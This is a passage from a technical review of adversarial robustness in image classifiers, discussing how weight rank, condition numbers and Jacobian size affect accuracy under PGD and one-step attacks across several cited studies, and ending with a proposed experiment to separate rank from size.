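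Goldblum and colleagues tested the claim on a larger network, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. To lower the rank of a trained network, they replaced its weight matrices with low-rank approximations, retrained it and repeated the process. To raise the effective rank, they clipped the largest singular values. The table gives accuracy under 20 steps of PGD.

| Training | Rank | Clean images | 1/255 | 8/255 |
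| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Unchanged | 94.66% | 31.98% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary | Raised | 93.66% | 22.01% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary | Lowered | 94.44% | 31.53% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | Unchanged | 79.37% | 74.27% | 35.38% |
| Adversarial | Raised | 80.00% | 74.92% | 35.55% |
| Adversarial | Lowered | 78.34% | 73.19% | 33.68% |

They conclude that rank plays little or no role. That fits the adversarially trained networks well, since those networks lost 1.7 points at 8/255 when their rank was lowered and gained 0.2 when it was raised. It fits the ordinary networks less well, because they lost ten points at 1/255 when their rank was raised. Lowering the rank did not help either kind of network. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) says the relationship between effective rank and robustness depends on context, and cites Langenberg and colleagues for a link between low rank and robustness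 under adversarial training. The ResNet-18 results count against that link.

### When the remaining singular values grow

Low-rank training also saves memory and computation, but engineers who use it for that purpose have tended to find that it makes networks easier to attack. It stores each weight matrix as W = USVᵀ, where U and V each have only r orthonormal columns and S is an r × r matrix. Training updates these three small factors, and the singular values of W are those of S.

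In *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints*, Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023) tracked the condition numbers of LeNet5's layers during training on MNIST. The condition numbers grew moderately in the full network but sharply under three low-rank methods that removed 80% of the parameters. The researchers attribute the sharp growth to the few remaining singular values becoming very large to compensate for the missing parameters.

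A layer with a high condition number can amplify a disturbance more than the signal. If the condition number is 200, the layer amplifies a disturbance along its strongest direction 200 times as much as an input along its weakest non-null direction. A disturbance 0.5% as long as that input can then be just as large in the layer's output.

The paper uses the condition number to bound the relative change in a network's output, but the bound fails for inputs with a large null component. For example, a matrix that keeps x₁ and discards x₂ has a single non-zero singular value, 1, so its condition number is 1. For the input (0.01, 1), a step of 0.01 along x₁ is 1% of the input's length, yet it doubles the output. Low-rank layers have many null directions, so their condition numbers may not reflect this kind of fragility.

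The remedy, CondLR, clips the singular values of S into a narrow band after every training step. The band is centred on their root mean square and is narrow enough to keep the condition number at most 1 + τ. With τ = 0.5, singular values of 4, 2 and 1 become about 3.2, 2.1 and 2.1. The rank is still three, but the largest value has fallen by about a fifth. The table gives results for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 under a one-step attack with a maximum-norm budget of 0.006, or about 1.5/255.

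| Training | Parameters removed | Clean images | Under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full rank | 0% | 90.87% | 46.40% |
| Full rank, condition number 1 (Cayley SGD) | 0% | 89.65% | 45.08% |
| Plain low rank | 50% | 89.95% | 38.56% |
| Plain low rank | 80% | 88.06% | 32.34% |
| CondLR, at most 1.1 | 50% | 91.17% | 52.12% |
| CondLR, at most 1.1 | 80% | 90.63% | 37.60% |
| CondLR, exactly 1 | 50% | 91.31% | 41.57% |
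| CondLR, exactly 1 | 80% | 90.54% | 42.37% |

Constraining the condition number more than made up for the lost robustness in one case and recovered part of it in the other three. But the condition number can't fully explain robustness, because the full-rank network with a condition number of 1 was slightly less robust than the ordinary one, and at 50% compression a limit of 1.1 worked much better than a limit of exactly 1.

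In *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*, Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake (2025) replaced the clipping with a penalty on the spread of the squared singular values. For one layer of VGG16, trained on a set of aerial photographs called UCM, they report singular values from 0.94 to 1.86 in the full-rank network and from 0.82 to 2.78 in the low-rank network. The condition number rose from 1.97 to 3.38, mostly because the largest singular value grew. They warn that the differences may be smaller in other layers.

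They then tested three networks on two datasets, removing 73–96% of the parameters. The table gives accuracy under a one-step Euclidean attack of strength 0.3. Clean accuracy was always within a percentage point of the full-rank network's, so it can't explain the differences in the table.

| Data | Network | Full rank | Low rank | Low rank with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCM | VGG16 | 54.96% | 43.39% | 53.30% |
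| UCM | VGG11 | 39.45% | 28.92% | 32.85% |
| UCM | ViT | 89.71% | 62.45% | 69.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 34.97% | 28.74% | 32.77% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG11 | 31.76% | 21.59% | 30.77% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 32.09% | 30.32% | 38.05% |

Low rank reduced robustness in all six cases, and the penalty recovered some or all of the loss. This pattern doesn't hold for every attack. Under the strongest version of the Mixup attack, the plain low-rank VGG16 on CIFAR-10 kept 38.98% accuracy, while the full-rank model kept 16.12%.

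### One penalty with opposite results

Barsbey and colleagues used the same nuclear-norm penalty as Langenberg and colleagues and got the opposite result. They trained an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 400 units, and its accuracy under attack fell sharply as the penalty increased.

The results probably disagree because the two studies treated the size of the weights differently. Barsbey and colleagues rescaled the weight matrix at every training step to keep its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared singular values) constant. With the norm fixed at 1, going from a hundred equal singular values to four raises each remaining value from 0.1 to 0.5. Langenberg and colleagues let the norm vary, so their penalty could shrink all the singular values together.

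The network's behaviour under attack fits this explanation. As the penalty grew, adversarial perturbations lined up more closely with the strongest singular directions and changed the hidden layer more, relative to its response to the clean image. When Barsbey and colleagues left the norm free and used a penalty that switches off whole units, the weights shrank, which helps robustness, but they also became concentrated in fewer units, which hurts it. The harm from concentration eventually outweighed the benefit of smaller weights.

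Concentrating a network's weights in a few directions may do harm that increasing their size does not. When Barsbey and colleagues increased only the Frobenius norm, the network became more vulnerable to perturbations tailored to each image. When they held the norm fixed and concentrated the weights, it also became more vulnerable to universal perturbations, presumably because the same few directions were now sensitive for many images.

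The size of the Jacobian has a large effect on robustness by itself. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) trained LeNet models on MNIST to have Jacobians of chosen sizes, with eight models for each size. Attacks succeeded more often against models with larger Jacobians. The paper advises measuring the Jacobian's size before attributing a difference in robustness to anything else.

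### Jacobians of robust networks

Adversarial training also affects the size of the Jacobian. In *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) show that a PGD attack on the logits works much like power iteration. Each step multiplies the perturbation by J and then by Jᵀ, which turns it towards the strongest singular direction. Training the network to keep its logits stable under such a perturbation amounts to penalising the Jacobian's largest singular value near the data. This equivalence holds as long as the logits are linear over the length of the perturbation. In their experiments, perturbations aligned with the strongest singular directions, and adversarial training reduced the singular values.

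If training reduced only the largest singular value, effective rank would rise. In the list of five singular values, cutting the largest from 2 to 1 raises the stable rank from 1.3 to 2.3. *Regularizing deep networks using efficient layerwise adversarial training* (2017) instead reports a fall in effective rank in a small network with hidden layers of 1,024 and 512 units. After one-step adversarial training, the Jacobian had fewer dominant singular values and they fell off faster, but the network's response was also much weaker in every direction. Because the size of the response and the effective rank fell together, we can't tell from this network's spectrum which of the two matters for robustness.

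Johnson and Rim matched the robustness of 40-step PGD training with roughly a ninth of the computation by weakening just a few directions, but only for perturbations up to 1.2% of the image's length.

In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units one layer at a time, freezing each layer before starting the next. Each layer's loss combined cross-entropy, computed through a fixed random output layer, with a term that directly shaped the representation by keeping the ratio of between-class to within-class distances near a chosen value. On MNIST and a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, these networks lost accuracy more slowly under a one-step attack and under random noise than a network trained end to end, and readouts from deeper layers were more robust.

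The activities also became lower-dimensional with depth, as measured by the entropy of their covariance eigenvalues. Ren and colleagues attribute the robustness to this. But the covariance measures how activities vary between images, not how sensitive they are to changes in any one image, and training also changed the distances between classes. The one-step attack is also weak evidence here, because the network's tanh units have almost no slope when strongly active, so the attack may not have a useful gradient.

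### Separating rank from size

A cleaner experiment would vary the rank of the output Fisher matrix while holding the largest eigenvalue, confidence and clean accuracy fixed. Barsbey and colleagues come closest to this, but they hold the Frobenius norm constant, which lets the largest singular value grow as the rank falls.

One way to vary the rank is to compute a CIFAR-10 network's ten logits from a layer of k units, which limits the rank to k. Even two units are enough to distinguish ten classes. If the classes' weight vectors are evenly spaced around a circle, each class has the highest logit in its own 36° sector. Networks with k from 2 to 9 could therefore all do the task, though those with smaller k might need longer training.

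The networks must have the same clean accuracy because a network can become more robust by becoming less accurate. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) points out that no perturbation can change the answer of a network that gives every image the same one. The experimenter could train all the networks to the same accuracy and compare them only on images that every network classifies correctly. Matching those images by the difference between their top two logits would control for confidence. A penalty on the Jacobian, tuned separately for each k, could then match the largest eigenvalues across networks.

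The experiment would use several strong attacks to find the smallest perturbation that fools the network on each image, then compare the perturbation sizes across values of k. If low rank protects a network, the perturbations should be largest at k = 2. If losing features makes it fragile, they should be smallest at k = 2. If only the largest eigenvalue matters, k should make no difference.

In a linear model with two classes, the rank k would not affect the distance to the decision boundary, because confidence and the largest eigenvalue together determine it. Any effect of rank would have to come from the other eight classes or from changes in the gradient on the path to the boundary. That effect could be small, so the experiment would also need a series of networks with k fixed and the eigenvalue varied, to check whether it can detect the eigenvalue's effect on the smallest fooling perturbation.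 If it can't, it could not rule out an effect of rank.
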